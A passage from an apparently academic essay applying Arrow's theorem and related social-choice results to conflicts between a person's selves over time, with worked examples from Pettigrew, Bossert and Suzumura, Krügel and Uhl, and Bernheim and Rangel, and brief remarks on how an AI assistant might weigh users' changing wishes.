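Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind researchers, use a different kind of voter in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They model people as deciding by predicting what someone like them would do in the situation, and compare this to how a language model works. In their model, other people encourage some behaviour and discourage the rest over a person's lifetime, and these patterns settle in memory as influences, each with its own ranking. The influences are the voters, and an individual choice combines them. For example,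 someone planning a holiday may have a health-conscious side that prefers the beach to the mountains, an adventurous side that prefers the mountains to a cultural trip, and an intellectual side that prefers the cultural trip to the beach.

Leibo and colleagues are not troubled by this circle, because the way a choice arises usually makes one side of the person more prominent. They treat Arrow's conditions as descriptions that people may or may not fit. Following Steedman and Krause, they describe a person ruled by one influence as a "fanatic". People often violate independence. In experiments, adding an irrelevant option can reverse someone's preference between two others. This account is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't help a person who notices that the framing of a question will determine the answer and wants to know which answer to accept.

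### One life, one profile

Of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain looks the most out of place in a single life. With three options there are 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so three selves can produce 2,197 profiles. Only one of them will describe the person's actual life, and it's not obvious why the rule should have to handle the other 2,196.

Ian Little raised a similar objection about societies in 1952. He wrote that if tastes change, we may expect a new social ordering, but we don't demand that it bear any particular relation to the old one. Paul Samuelson agreed that one profile is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule can easily cover every profile if its result for one needn't be related to its result for any other. The difficulty comes from the independence condition, which links the results for different profiles, so Little was really objecting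 to that link.

Arrow's own reason for the first condition was that a society has to choose its rule before it knows what people will want. Similarly, a 20-year-old knows her present ranking but not the ones she will have at 45 and 65, so a rule she adopts now must cover a range of possible profiles, though perhaps not all of them. If she can be confident that her preferences will drift in one direction, majority rule will work.

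The designers of an AI assistant that serves many people can't make that assumption. They must decide how it will weigh earlier against later wishes before they know who its users are, and with enough users it will meet lives of almost every pattern. Binder likewise argues, in general terms, that a procedure for combining the parts of a person should work for different people. The theorem needs only enough variety that the selves can rank some three of the options in every possible way.

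In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem that use only one profile, so they don't require the treatment of one user to constrain the treatment of another. These versions replace independence with neutrality, which requires the overall ranking to treat the pairs x, y and z, w alike if the selves who prefer x to y are the same ones who prefer z to w, and those who prefer y to x are the same ones who prefer w to z.

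A life with two selves illustrates the idea. The young self ranks three options ABC, and the old self ranks them BCA. They disagree about A and B and about A and C, and the young self prefers A in both cases. Neutrality therefore leaves three possibilities.

- A is above both B and C. The young self has won both disagreements.
- A is below both. The old self has won both.
- A ties with both. By transitivity B must then tie with C, but both selves prefer B to C, so the Pareto principle forbids it.

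The same self must win both disagreements, and by neutrality it also wins every other disagreement in the profile. If neither self is ever indifferent, the winner's ranking is the overall ranking. The argument uses only the preferences in this one life. With more selves, a similar argument works only if the profile contains enough options and enough disagreement.

This dictatorship may not be worth worrying about. The economist Aanund Hylland pointed out that a dictator in a single profile may just be someone who happens to be on the winning side of every issue. For example, when a person's successive selves have single-crossing preferences, the middle self wins every vote only because a majority always agrees with it.

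Neutrality is also easy to reject, because it makes the content of the options irrelevant. Samuelson thought this absurd for societies, since a rule that takes from the rich to give to the poor would also have to take from the poor to give to the rich whenever the pattern of preferences was the same. Within a life, most people would want to allow the young self more say over how to spend the twenties and the old self more say over how to spend retirement, which neutrality would forbid. The single-profile theorems bring the problem back for anyone who thinks that only the pattern of preferences should count, but few people have a reason to think so about their own lives.

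Someone who accepts Arrow's other conditions and agrees that the rule must cover every profile can't make this reply, because power over one pair of options then extends to every other pair. The first part of the proof showed this without assuming neutrality.

### Settling for less than an ordering

If no acceptable rule always gives an ordering, perhaps a person can manage with something weaker. The economist James Buchanan made a related complaint, recounted in Levi (1982), that Arrow treated society as though it were an agent with preferences of its own to maximise. This complaint seems weaker when the group is a person, since a person is a clear case of an agent. But part of the dispute is whether a series of time-slices forms one agent in the sense that requires one ranking. Schwartz still blamed the ordering condition even after he had extended Arrow's problem to individual decisions.

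Arrow's second reason for the condition was that a choice made from an ordering doesn't depend on the sequence in which the options are compared, while the result of voting in rounds depends on which pair comes first. Charles Plott later showed that this requires only strict preference to be transitive, not indifference. Amartya Sen proved in 1969 that some rules meet this weaker demand along with all of Arrow's other conditions.

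But Allan Gibbard showed in the same year that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a group of selves whose unanimous strict preference always becomes the overall preference. Each oligarch also has a veto, so if it strictly prefers x to y, the overall ranking can't put y above x.

For example, in January Alice ranked her meal plans, from best to worst, as salads, soups, burgers. In June she ranked them burgers, soups, salads, and in December soups, burgers, salads. All three selves ranked having no plan last.

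| Oligarchs | Overall result |
|---|---|
| January, June and December | the three plans tie, above no plan |
| June and December | soups and burgers tie, then salads, then no plan |
| June | burgers, soups, salads, no plan |

If every self is an oligarch, Alice learns only that she should have some plan, which already follows from the Pareto principle. A smaller oligarchy settles more comparisons but leaves out more of her life, and an oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. Greaves and Lederman object to a similar rule for combining people's judgements about well-being, under which one situation is at least as good as another only if everyone judges that it is. When people's views differ widely, this rule leaves most comparisons open. Vetoes seem especially unattractive within a single life, because a brief phase of extreme views would have as much power to block a decision as forty settled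 years.

Another possibility is to let each self leave some pairs of options unranked, since a person of 20 may have no view about retirement homes. Binder allows this for parts of an identity that exist together, but her results also apply to selves at different times. If only one self has a preference between two options, it seems reasonable that this preference should prevail. Suppose the early self prefers the city to the suburbs and the coast to a farm, the late self prefers the suburbs to the coast and a farm to the city, and neither has any other views. The two selves don't disagree about any pair, but the overall ranking is a cycle that puts the city above the suburbs, the suburbs above the coast, the coast above the farm, and the farm above the city.

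Binder also gives a condition that prevents this. If one part of the person prefers x to y and another prefers y to z, some part must prefer x to z. The example violates this condition because the early self prefers the city to the suburbs and the late self prefers the suburbs to the coast, but neither has a view on the city and the coast. When the condition holds, a simple rule works: rank x above y if at least one part prefers x and none prefers y. The rule suits a person whose values overlap a good deal, but it is of little use to someone whose selves contradict each other, because it leaves unranked every pair on which they disagree.

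A person may also have conflicting rankings at a single moment. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List drops Arrow's assumption that each voter has just one ordering and lets voters rank the options along several dimensions. An impossibility result still follows, and the risk is now that one dimension will dominate, as well as that one voter will.

### Identical rankings, different strengths

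Independence of irrelevant alternatives has fewer defenders than its role in the theorem would suggest. Arrow's best-known argument for it was that if a candidate dies after the votes are in, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what voters felt about the dead candidate. Critics have replied that this example removes an option from a single profile, whereas independence compares two profiles with the same options. Arrow later added that one can observe preferences only among options that are available. This argument has some force for past selves, who leave little evidence of how they would have ranked things they could never have had. But independence also excludes easily observed preferences about available options. Another defence is that rules like the Borda count encourage tactical voting, which matters here only if a self can misreport or alter its preferences.

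Pettigrew argues against independence with an example of two people, each choosing among five careers. Both have a present self who prefers being a police officer to being a librarian, and two equally likely future selves who prefer the reverse. Independence therefore requires the overall ranking of these two careers to be the same for both people. But their complete rankings are very different. The first person's present self ranks police officer first and librarian second, while the second person's ranks police officer first and librarian last. If each ranking gives five points for first place, down to one for last, and we average over the possible futures, librarian wins for the first person by 4.5 to 4.25, and police officer wins for the second by 3.5 to 2.25. This seems better than treating them alike, because a large gap in someone's ranking is some sign of a strong preference.

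A ranking is only a rough sign of how strongly a person feels about each option. Someone who ranks five careers might love the first and care almost nothing for the other four, or might love all five nearly equally. Pettigrew's next example gives the strengths directly, with two groups of three scoring two options, a and b.

| | First group: a | First group: b | Second group: a | Second group: b |
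|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Voter 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups, the first and third voters prefer a and the second prefers b. The averages favour a in the first group and b in the second. If the voters are three selves of one person, a rule based only on their rankings must select the same option in both lives, even though in the second life one self strongly prefers b and the other two only slightly prefer a.

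With just these two options, no rule based on orderings can distinguish the groups, because the orderings contain too little information. This includes rules that violate independence, such as the Borda count. Once the scores are available, Pettigrew can meet versions of all Arrow's conditions by taking a weighted average of them. If every self scores a above b, a has the higher average. If each self's weight is above zero and below one, no self is a dictator. If the weights are fixed in advance, an option's overall score depends only on the selves' scores for that option, which is a numerical form of independence.

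### Comparing strength of preference across selves

A weighted average makes sense only if one self's points are worth as much as another's. In the first group above, multiplying both of the second voter's scores by 20 raises a's score to 80 and b's to 100. This voter's ranking and the ratios between the gaps in the scores stay the same, but the totals become 97 for a and 104 for b, which reverses the result. Escaping Arrow's theorem therefore requires both a measure of how strongly each self feels and a common unit for comparing those measurements across selves.

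Measuring how strongly one self wants something is easier than comparing that strength between selves. Pettigrew uses a standard method based on gambles, in which the person's worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 100. If they would be equally happy with a particular career or with a gamble that has a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the career scores 70. But the 0 and 100 are arbitrary, so someone else's 70, or the same person's 70 ten years later, may represent a weaker or stronger desire.

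Arrow thought that adding one person's satisfaction to another's made no sense, and Leibo and colleagues take the same view of the influences within a person. For example, someone may belong to a religious group that forbids alcohol and is indifferent between brands of Scotch, and also to a whisky club that favours the smoky ones. Leibo and colleagues see no way to put the two sets of attitudes on one scale, and think that people follow one in some settings and the other elsewhere. This is a fair account of many everyday choices, but it doesn't help with a choice that binds both selves, such as a career.

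Comparison may be easier within a life than between lives. People remember what they used to want, and say without apparent confusion that they care less about football than they did at 15. A later self usually knows an earlier one better than it knows a neighbour. But this evidence is mostly about past selves, and the hardest decisions require a comparison with selves who don't exist yet.

The simplest of the several methods Pettigrew tests is to assume that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best equally good. He objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse disasters. Each new disaster becomes his worst outcome, with a score of 0, and the scores of other outcomes rise. Michael's score for a lemon ice cream therefore goes up when he thinks of a new form of torture, even though his desire for ice cream hasn't changed.

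The economist John Harsanyi proposed using empathy to compare people's welfare. You imagine being one person in one situation and another person in a different situation, and judge which you would prefer. Within a life, you might compare being yourself at 30 without a job with being yourself at 60 with a child who has lost their job. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't imagine a change such as parenthood accurately enough to make such judgements beforehand.

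Even perfect imagination might not settle these comparisons. Greaves and Lederman point out that different people may make them differently, and that someone who combines their judgements into one ranking faces Arrow's problem again. The same could happen among selves. The young self may judge that its ambitions are stronger than the old self's wish for rest, and the old self may judge the reverse. Greaves and Lederman conclude that anyone who relies on such judgements should give up independence when combining them. That is workable, but it may leave the conflict between selves unresolved even after their strengths of preference have been compared.

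Pettigrew's own proposal uses memory of changes. He considers Aneri, who expects that training as a police officer would make her value conformity more. She might try to align her earlier and later scales using something that hasn't changed, such as her liking for chocolate ice cream. Pettigrew shows that this only partly works, because a complete outcome includes her career as well as her dessert, and she now values every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she did. At most, the difference that ice cream makes to an outcome's value has stayed the same. That gives the two scales a common unit, which is enough when the same selves will exist whatever she chooses. When her choice affects which selves will exist, the scales also need a common zero.

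She can fix both by comparing a change over time with a difference at one time. Suppose her earlier self gave one complete outcome a score of 60 and another a score of 50. If she judges that her liking for the second has since fallen by as much as that 10-point gap, its later score is 40. One more such judgement, about a different outcome, fixes the later scale, just as two known temperatures are enough to convert one thermometer's readings into another's.

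People probably can't make such judgements precisely, but often they don't need to. In the first of Pettigrew's two groups, option a has the higher average unless one of the second voter's points is worth more than thirteen of anyone else's. In the second group, option b has the higher average unless one of that voter's points is worth less than a third of anyone else's. Someone who is sure only that their desires at 25 and at 45 were roughly equally strong could settle both cases. The method is least reliable when the averages are close, or when one self's desires were so intense, or so alien to the person now, that even a rough comparison is a guess.

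## Rule by the first, the present or the last self, from 1978

A person who can't compare how strongly their selves feel can use only each self's ranking of the options. Any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must then make one self a dictator, but his theorem doesn't determine which one. Copying the 20-year-old's ranking meets those conditions just as well as copying the 60-year-old's. The first results that determined which self is the dictator came from work on successive generations, and they depend on an extra condition about time.

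### Why the first generation rules

In *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, Ferejohn and Page (1978) asked which ways of choosing between present and future benefits are fair. Their voters are infinitely many generations, one for each period. The options are streams, endless lists with one outcome per period, and every generation ranks whole streams.

They added stationarity to Arrow's conditions. Stationarity requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when we delay both by the same amount of time. If P ranks above Q, it must still do so after we put the same outcome at the start of both and move everything else one period later.

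Under these conditions the first generation must be the dictator. Bossert and Suzumura (2012) prove this using four streams in *Multi-Profile Intertemporal Social Choice*. They consider the case where every generation cares only about its own period and prefers a good one to a bad one.

| Stream | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | good | bad | good | bad | alternating |
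| Q | bad | good | bad | good | alternating |
| R | good | good | bad | good | alternating |
| S | bad | bad | good | bad | alternating |

Adding a good period at the start turns P into R and Q into P. Adding a bad period at the start turns P into Q and Q into S.

The proof also needs two facts that follow from Arrow's conditions. If we divide the voters into two groups, exactly one is decisive. And if two groups are decisive, the voters who belong to both also form a decisive group.

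1. Odd-numbered generations prefer P to Q and even-numbered ones prefer Q to P, so one of these groups is decisive.
2. Suppose it is the even-numbered generations, so that Q ranks above P. With a good period in front of both, stationarity puts P above R. With a bad period in front of both, it puts S above Q. The full ranking is S, Q, P, R. But every even-numbered generation prefers R to S, so these generations can't be decisive after all.
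3. The odd-numbered generations are therefore decisive, and P ranks above Q. The same two moves now give the ranking R, P, Q, S.
4. Generations 3, 5, 7 and so on all prefer S to R, and they have lost. They are not decisive, so everyone else is: generation 1 together with the even-numbered generations.
5. Generation 1 is the only one that belongs to both decisive groups, so it is decisive alone.

Ferejohn and Page concluded that discounting fails a test of fairness "in a surprisingly strong fashion". Discounting at a constant rate is the best-known way of satisfying stationarity. But their conclusion depends on using only orderings. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit one period later counts for nine-tenths of its value. A planner who adds up discounted benefits would therefore take one unit from the first generation to give two to the second, since those two count as 1.8. A first generation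 that was a dictator would never allow that.

### From impossibility to a chronological dictatorship

Ferejohn and Page had shown who must be the dictator under any rule that meets their conditions, but they had not shown that such a rule exists. Edward Packel proved in 1980 that none does. If generations may have any preferences, stationarity already conflicts with the Pareto principle.

In *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2010) adapt his proof, which needs only one profile. Suppose odd-numbered generations want tea in their own period and even-numbered ones want coffee. Suppose also that when two streams give generation 1 the same drink, it prefers the stream in which generation 3 gets tea.

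| Stream | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | coffee | coffee | tea | coffee | alternating |
| L | coffee | tea | coffee | tea | alternating |
| M | tea | coffee | tea | coffee | alternating |

Everyone prefers K to L, so the Pareto principle puts K above L. From generation 2 onwards, each generation gets its favourite drink in K and the wrong one in L. Generation 1 gets coffee either way, but prefers K because it is pleased for generation 3. Removing the coffee that begins both streams turns K into L and L into M, so stationarity puts L above M. But the Pareto principle puts M above L, because everyone gets their favourite drink in M and nobody does in L.

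Even a dictatorship of generation 1 fails here, because generation 1's own ranking isn't stationary, so a rule that copies it isn't stationary either. The proof doesn't use independence or transitivity, so giving up either of them doesn't help. Its weak point when applied to a single life is the profile, since a self that cared what the self two periods later drinks, but not what its immediate successor drinks, would be very odd.

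Packel avoided this problem by assuming that generation 1's preferences are themselves stationary. A rule that copies generation 1's ranking then works. If the rule must also satisfy independence and always produce an ordering, the only rules that work make generation 1 a dictator.

Bossert and Suzumura blame the stationarity condition instead. When Ferejohn and Page remove the first period from two streams, they still count the preferences of the generation that lived in it. Bossert and Suzumura remove those preferences too. They also assume that each generation cares only about its own period, and that the overall ranking ties two streams whenever every generation is indifferent between them. Only one rule that always produces an ordering satisfies these conditions together with the Pareto principle and independence. Under this rule, which they call a chronological dictatorship, generation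 1 decides between any two streams, generation 2 decides if generation 1 is indifferent, generation 3 decides if both are, and so on.

They consider it less extreme than the result of the original condition, since later generations can at least break ties. The improvement is small, because if generation 1 prefers tea even slightly, every stream that begins with tea ranks above every stream that begins with coffee, however badly things go afterwards.

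When generations care only about their own periods, a rule that applies generation 1's tastes to each period satisfies both the original condition and the Pareto principle. In a single life, this would mean choosing a 70-year-old's concerts according to their musical taste at 20.

### Time's direction, and lives that end

The first generation is special because time passes in only one direction, so we can remove periods only from the front of a stream. Under Bossert and Suzumura's version of the condition, a dictatorship of generation 2 fails when generations 2 and 3 disagree about two streams with the same first period. The rule initially ranks the streams as generation 2 does. Once we remove the first period and generation 1, the old generation 3 is in second place, so the rule ranks them as generation 3 does. The condition forbids this reversal. A dictator in any later place causes the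 same problem. A dictator in first place doesn't, because it is indifferent between streams with the same first period, so removing it overrides no preference.

These voters are an endless sequence of generations, so Arrow's conditions alone don't force a dictatorship, although mathematicians cannot explicitly write down any of the rules that avoid one. Adding stationarity excludes those rules and determines which generation is the dictator.

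Because a human life has finitely many selves, Arrow's theorem gives a dictator even without stationarity, but stationarity no longer determines which self it is. Suppose a working life has five decades and the last decade's self decides everything. If we remove the first decade, that self is still last and still decides. A rule that always follows the choice of the self at 45 passes the same test, as long as it identifies that self by date. The infinite model excludes both rules because it has no last self and applies one unchanging rule that identifies selves only by their place in the sequence.

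Part of the result carries over to a single life. If a person's rule identifies selves only by how far away they are ("me now", "me in ten years"), and its verdicts must still hold a year later, the only self it can safely follow is the present one, which is a different self each year.

### Fixed dictators and moving ones

"The first self rules" can describe two arrangements. Under a fixed dictator, the preferences of the self at one named date, such as a person's twentieth birthday, govern the rest of the life. Under present-self rule, each self decides while it is present, so the dictator changes at each date. This change causes no conflict in Bossert and Suzumura's model because no generation cares about later periods, but real selves do care about them, as Alice did in January when she had firm views on what she should eat in June.

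Suppose a woman can train as a musician or a physicist. Each course takes two years, and each new enrolment costs £2,000. Her preference between the two careers changes every year, but all her selves would rather finish either course than neither, and all dislike paying fees.

| Age | Preferred career | Fixed rule by the self at 20 | Present-self rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | music | starts music, pays | starts music, pays |
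| 21 | physics | finishes music | drops music, starts physics, pays |
| 22 | music | works as a musician | drops physics, starts music, pays |
| 23 | physics | works as a musician | drops music, starts physics, pays |

Under the fixed dictator, she never changes course and gets a qualification for £2,000. Present-self rule costs her £8,000 and leaves her with no qualification at 24. All four selves prefer the first outcome, including the two who wanted physics. Present-self rule therefore followed the wishes of the self in charge at each decision, but produced a result that every self ranks below another available one.

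The waste depends partly on each self expecting later selves to agree with it. If she realised at 21 that she would abandon physics a year later, she might finish the music course because it was the best result she could get.

Pettigrew gives a smaller example. A friend offers someone a free ticket to *In the Heights*. That person pays a little in the morning to have a ticket to *Hamilton* instead, then pays again in the afternoon to switch back, ending up with a ticket they could have had for nothing. Pettigrew denies that such losses prove anyone irrational, because by the same reasoning, every change of preference would be irrational. That seems right for someone who changes once, as Blandine did, but a person who loses a fee every year has a better reason to look for another rule.

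A fixed dictator wastes no fees on changes, but also prevents changes that would be worth the fee. If the woman had wanted music only at 20 and physics for the next forty years, she would still have to be a musician. The self at 20 is also no longer there to enforce her choice, so later selves must obey it voluntarily or she must bind them in advance.

### The case for each ruler

The best argument for an earlier self is that it made a commitment and often made sacrifices for it. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine gave up time with her friends to practise her instruments and study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Her schoolwork later got her the place to read physics. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother set aside her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let this tip a nearly even decision,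 and Pettigrew thinks Blandine may give her past selves some weight for the same reason.

Pettigrew is arguing against the philosopher Richard Brandt, who found it strange to decide anything partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Some cases do favour Brandt. The philosopher Richard Hare wanted to be an engine driver when he was a small boy. He asked whether this should count at all if someone offered him such a job just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. If we took the theorem's "first" voter literally, the small boy would decide, or perhaps the infant before him. Pettigrew's examples support giving some earlier selves a share in the decision, but not making any of them a dictator.

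The argument for rule by the present self is that only the present self can act or be consulted. Pettigrew adds that a person who had to weigh all their selves equally might feel alienated from their own choices. He holds that people may consider this when they set the weights, but it falls well short of justifying ignoring every other self.

The last self has seen the most and knows how the career and the marriage turned out, while the first self could only guess. But this is mainly a reason to trust the last self's beliefs, not to adopt its values. In practice, it also gains this knowledge after most of the decisions have been made, so under last-self rule the earlier selves have to follow a forecast of its judgment.

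On a deathbed, the present self and the last self are the same. If past selves get no weight, as Brandt held, then Bill, the dying atheist, should send for the priest he now wants. Brandt tried to avoid this conclusion by saying that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and that we should ignore it. Pettigrew replies that Brandt has then given no weight to Bill's past selves or his present one, which leaves nothing to base the decision on.

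Pettigrew's main objection applies whichever self rules. Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer, and she expects police training to change her values. Conservation work suits her present values, but police work would suit her later ones very slightly better. If her present self rules, it can't consider how well police work would come to suit her, except where that serves her present values. If her future police self rules, it can't consider the fact that she doesn't yet have its values. Pettigrew thinks a good decision must weigh both considerations, which no single ruling self can do. Letting the other selves break ties doesn't help, because Aneri's selves are not indifferent between the two jobs.

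This seems decisive if Aneri can compare the strength of her present and future preferences even roughly. If she can't, she has no way to weigh them against each other, and she may have to obey a single self to get a complete and consistent ranking.

### Calling one self the rational one

Economists often choose between a person's selves by calling one of them biased. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, point out that economists side with opposite selves in cases that look almost the same. Present bias is greater impatience about delays that start now than about equal delays that start later. When economists diagnose it, they usually take the earlier self's plan as the person's true preference. When they assume instead that preferences depend on a person's state, such as being hungry or cold, they usually side with the later self, who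 experiences the result. They then say that the earlier self had "projection bias", a tendency to expect future wants to resemble present ones.

Economists model projection bias with a number α between 0 and 1:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state.

Suppose an office worker who has just eaten orders a snack for next week, when she will be hungry. Chocolate is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and an apple is worth 7 either way. If α is 0.5, she predicts that the chocolate will be worth 6, so she orders the apple. A week later she wants the chocolate. Her choices would be the same if she had predicted the 10 correctly but ordered the apple because, while full, she disapproved of what she would want. They would also be the same if hunger had nothing to do with it and she found chocolate hard to resist when it was in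 front of her.

| Explanation | Supposed mistake | Self to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | the later self overvalues immediate pleasure | the one who ordered |
| Projection bias | the earlier self misjudged what she would want | the one who eats |
| Disagreement between selves | none | neither has a special claim |

Read and Van Leeuwen ran an experiment much like this in 1998. Office workers chose snacks a week ahead, some while hungry and some while full. When the day came, the experimenters pretended to have lost the list and asked everyone to choose again. People changed their choice more often if their hunger differed from the week before. Read and Van Leeuwen concluded that people had projected their current wants onto the future. Krügel and Uhl answer that nobody asked the participants whether they were trying to please their later selves or to restrain them.

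A 2008 experiment by Sayette and colleagues gives some support to this reply. Smokers named the smallest payment they would accept to wait another five minutes for a cigarette at a later session, after at least 12 hours without nicotine. Those who had smoked normally before naming a price asked for less than those who were already craving, and changed their price more when the session came. But they had forecast the strength of their urge about as well as the craving smokers had, so they may have understood the urge and disapproved of it, rather than mispredicted it.

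Repetition is another reason to doubt that misprediction explains everything. Krügel and Uhl retell a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who as a boy saw a film about an Antarctic explorer and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket fewer. Night after night, he woke up too cold to fetch the blanket and swore to put it back the next day, but at bedtime he was warm and left it off again. It is hard to believe that he kept forgetting the cold, so more plausibly the warm boy and the cold boy disagreed, and the warm boy always made the decision.

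An experimenter could test whether people are trying to please a later self or restrain it by offering to make their early choice binding. Only those trying to restrain it would have a reason to accept. None of the studies of projection bias that Krügel and Uhl discuss included such an offer. Even this test wouldn't separate a disagreement between states from present bias, since a person's state can change only as time passes. Krügel and Uhl know of only one experiment that has tried to separate them, their own study of getting up early. It found that rested and unrested selves disagreed about the value of sleep in a way that the passage of time did not explain.

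If observers can't tell which explanation is true, they can choose the one that suits them. A manager who wants to keep chocolate out of the office can diagnose present bias and enforce last week's orders for apples, while one who wants to sell chocolate can diagnose projection bias and cancel them. Krügel and Uhl conclude that almost any intervention can be justified this way. In an earlier version, *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict* (2021), they also question the habit of treating the impulsive self as the defective one. Following Schelling, they suggest that it may be the only self that understands how good a moment of indulgence is.

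Krügel and Uhl's argument is strongest against outsiders who claim to know a person's true preference from choices alone. It doesn't show that the selves are always equal, because other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons, could sometimes reveal a simple mistake. They recommend restraint until someone has produced such evidence. But restraint usually favors the present self, because it is the one who can act. An assistant that has received Alice's order for fast food can't stand back, since it must either place the order or refuse.

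## What follows when all the selves agree, from 1979

Alice's selves disagree about fast food, and every rule for settling such disagreements has a drawback. Cases where all the selves agree should be easier, since the Pareto principle requires the overall ranking to respect their agreement. Arrow made the principle one of several conditions, but economists also use it alone to judge the combined result of successive selves' choices. That result can violate the principle even when every self chose sensibly.

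### Selves who act sensibly and all lose

In *Intertemporally Inconsistent Preferences and the Rate of Consumption* (1979), the economist Steven Goldman modeled a series of generations living off a store of a single good. The generations can also stand for one person's successive selves. Each does the best it can, given what its successors will do, yet they can end up with one result even though they would all prefer a different one.

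A smaller example shows how this happens. On Friday, Saturday and Sunday, a woman can take 3 units of pleasure, but each time she does, she loses 5 units on Monday. Each self counts future units at half their value and ignores past pleasure. Indulging therefore brings her 3 units now for a loss she counts as 2.5, so she indulges on all three days, whatever her other selves do.

Friday's self adds her own 3 units of pleasure to half of the 6 units still to come, then subtracts half of Monday's 15 units of displeasure, for a total of 3 + 3 − 7.5 = −1.5. Saturday's self gets 3 + 1.5 − 7.5 = −3, and Sunday's gets 3 − 7.5 = −4.5. Monday's self counts all 15 units of displeasure, for a total of −15. If none of them had indulged, all four totals would be zero.

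| Who indulges | Friday's total | Saturday's total | Sunday's total | Monday's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday only | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Saturday only | −1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Sunday only | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −5 |
| all three | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 | −15 |

If two or more selves indulge, all four are again worse off than if nobody had. The Pareto principle therefore rules out four of the eight possible weekends. It doesn't rank the other four, because each self who can indulge would most like to be the only one who does.

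*Who Are I* (He and Zhou 2021) describes three types of people with changing preferences, taken from a paper that Robert Strotz published in the 1950s. A naive person indulges on Friday and expects to abstain from Saturday on, but then does the same on Saturday. A sophisticated person foresees that her later selves will indulge, but this gives her no reason to abstain now, so she ends up in the bottom row of the table too. Someone who can bind herself on Friday indulges that day and makes her later selves abstain. According to the paper, no uniform criterion shows which type does best. The Pareto principle favors the person who binds herself in this example, since all four selves prefer "Friday only" to "all three", but it often won't identify a best type.

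Some people escape the trap by adopting a rule under which a minor lapse triggers a full relapse. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, models someone with present bias whose past use of a drug makes further use more attractive. If past use is low, this person can adopt such a rule, and the prospect of the relapse deters the lapse. Dong compares patterns of behaviour in which each choice depends only on the current state. For every stable pattern without such a rule, some stable pattern with one is better for some selves and worse for none. The woman's weekend is too short for a rule like this to work. Sunday's self would indulge anyway, because there is no later self who could relapse.

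### Never chosen when available

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a test that uses only a person's choices to judge whether one option is better for them than another. Option x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The date of a choice and the way the options are presented may affect what the person picks, but neither gives a choice more weight. If someone can choose between x and y on both days and picks x on Monday and y on Tuesday, the test doesn't rank the two options.

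The resulting ranking never contains a cycle. If it put A above B, B above C and C above A, a person offered all three would have to choose one, but couldn't, because an option is never chosen when one ranked above it is available. The ranking can still have gaps. Someone might choose A over B, B over C and C over A in pairs, but A when all three are on offer. The test then puts A above B and B above C, but doesn't rank A against C, since the person has chosen each when the other was available.

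If every self could choose from every set of options, and each followed its own consistent ranking, the test would give the same results as the Pareto principle. For Alice, it would again settle only that she should have some meal plan. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any test that settles more comparisons will sometimes imply that a person could have improved on an option they chose.

Because the principle never overrules a choice, a single dissenting self, even one that lasts only a month, can block any verdict, as each of Gibbard's oligarchs can. Splitting the rest of the life into more selves doesn't change the result, because they would only repeat the same ranking. The principle therefore avoids the problem of how many votes each period should get. An AI objective that required every possible self to agree would be just as easy to block.

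For people with present bias, the gaps can be very large. Suppose a woman counts every future benefit at 95% of its value, however distant it is, and will receive 100 units of benefit in a year. If someone offers her 90 units today, she refuses, because she counts the 100 as 95. But suppose she can cash in the benefit on any day for a smaller amount. On the last day before the payment, she would take 95. The day before that, she knows waiting will bring her only 95, so she would accept a little over 90. Working backwards, she would accept 22 units thirty days before the payment, and almost nothing a year before. Since she sometimes takes almost nothing when 100 is available, the test doesn't rank the 100 above that tiny amount. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their test may settle little about long-term decisions such as saving for retirement.

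They suggest filling some of the gaps by leaving out choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step into traffic coming from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car, and evidence about what they noticed can justify ignoring the choice. It would be harder to justify leaving out June's Alice, because she understands her options.

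We also cannot settle the matter by asking the person which of their selves to trust. Suppose someone chooses salad a day ahead but a burger at the table. They must decide between these two choices at some particular time. If they decide in advance, they are again deciding before the food is in front of them, which is the kind of decision in dispute.

### Votes for selves whose time has passed

The woman's selves all rejected a weekend of indulgence partly because none of them cared about pleasures that were over. If Sunday's self valued past pleasure in full, her total would be 3 + 3 + 3 − 7.5 = 1.5. She would then be glad that all three had indulged, and the selves would no longer agree. Economists usually assume that selves ignore the past, but Bernheim and Rangel object that nobody can test this assumption, because people cannot choose what has already happened.

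Their own test, applied to all her choices, doesn't rule out indulging all weekend either, because when she decides one day at a time she chooses to indulge on all three days, although she could have abstained throughout. They therefore consider counting only decisions that settle the whole weekend at once. On Friday she could make such a commitment, and she would rather commit to abstaining throughout than to indulging throughout. By Saturday it is too late to change Friday, so only Friday's self can choose between weekends that differ on Friday, and her preference decides. The only weekend that no other beats is then her favourite, in which she indulges on Friday and her later selves abstain.

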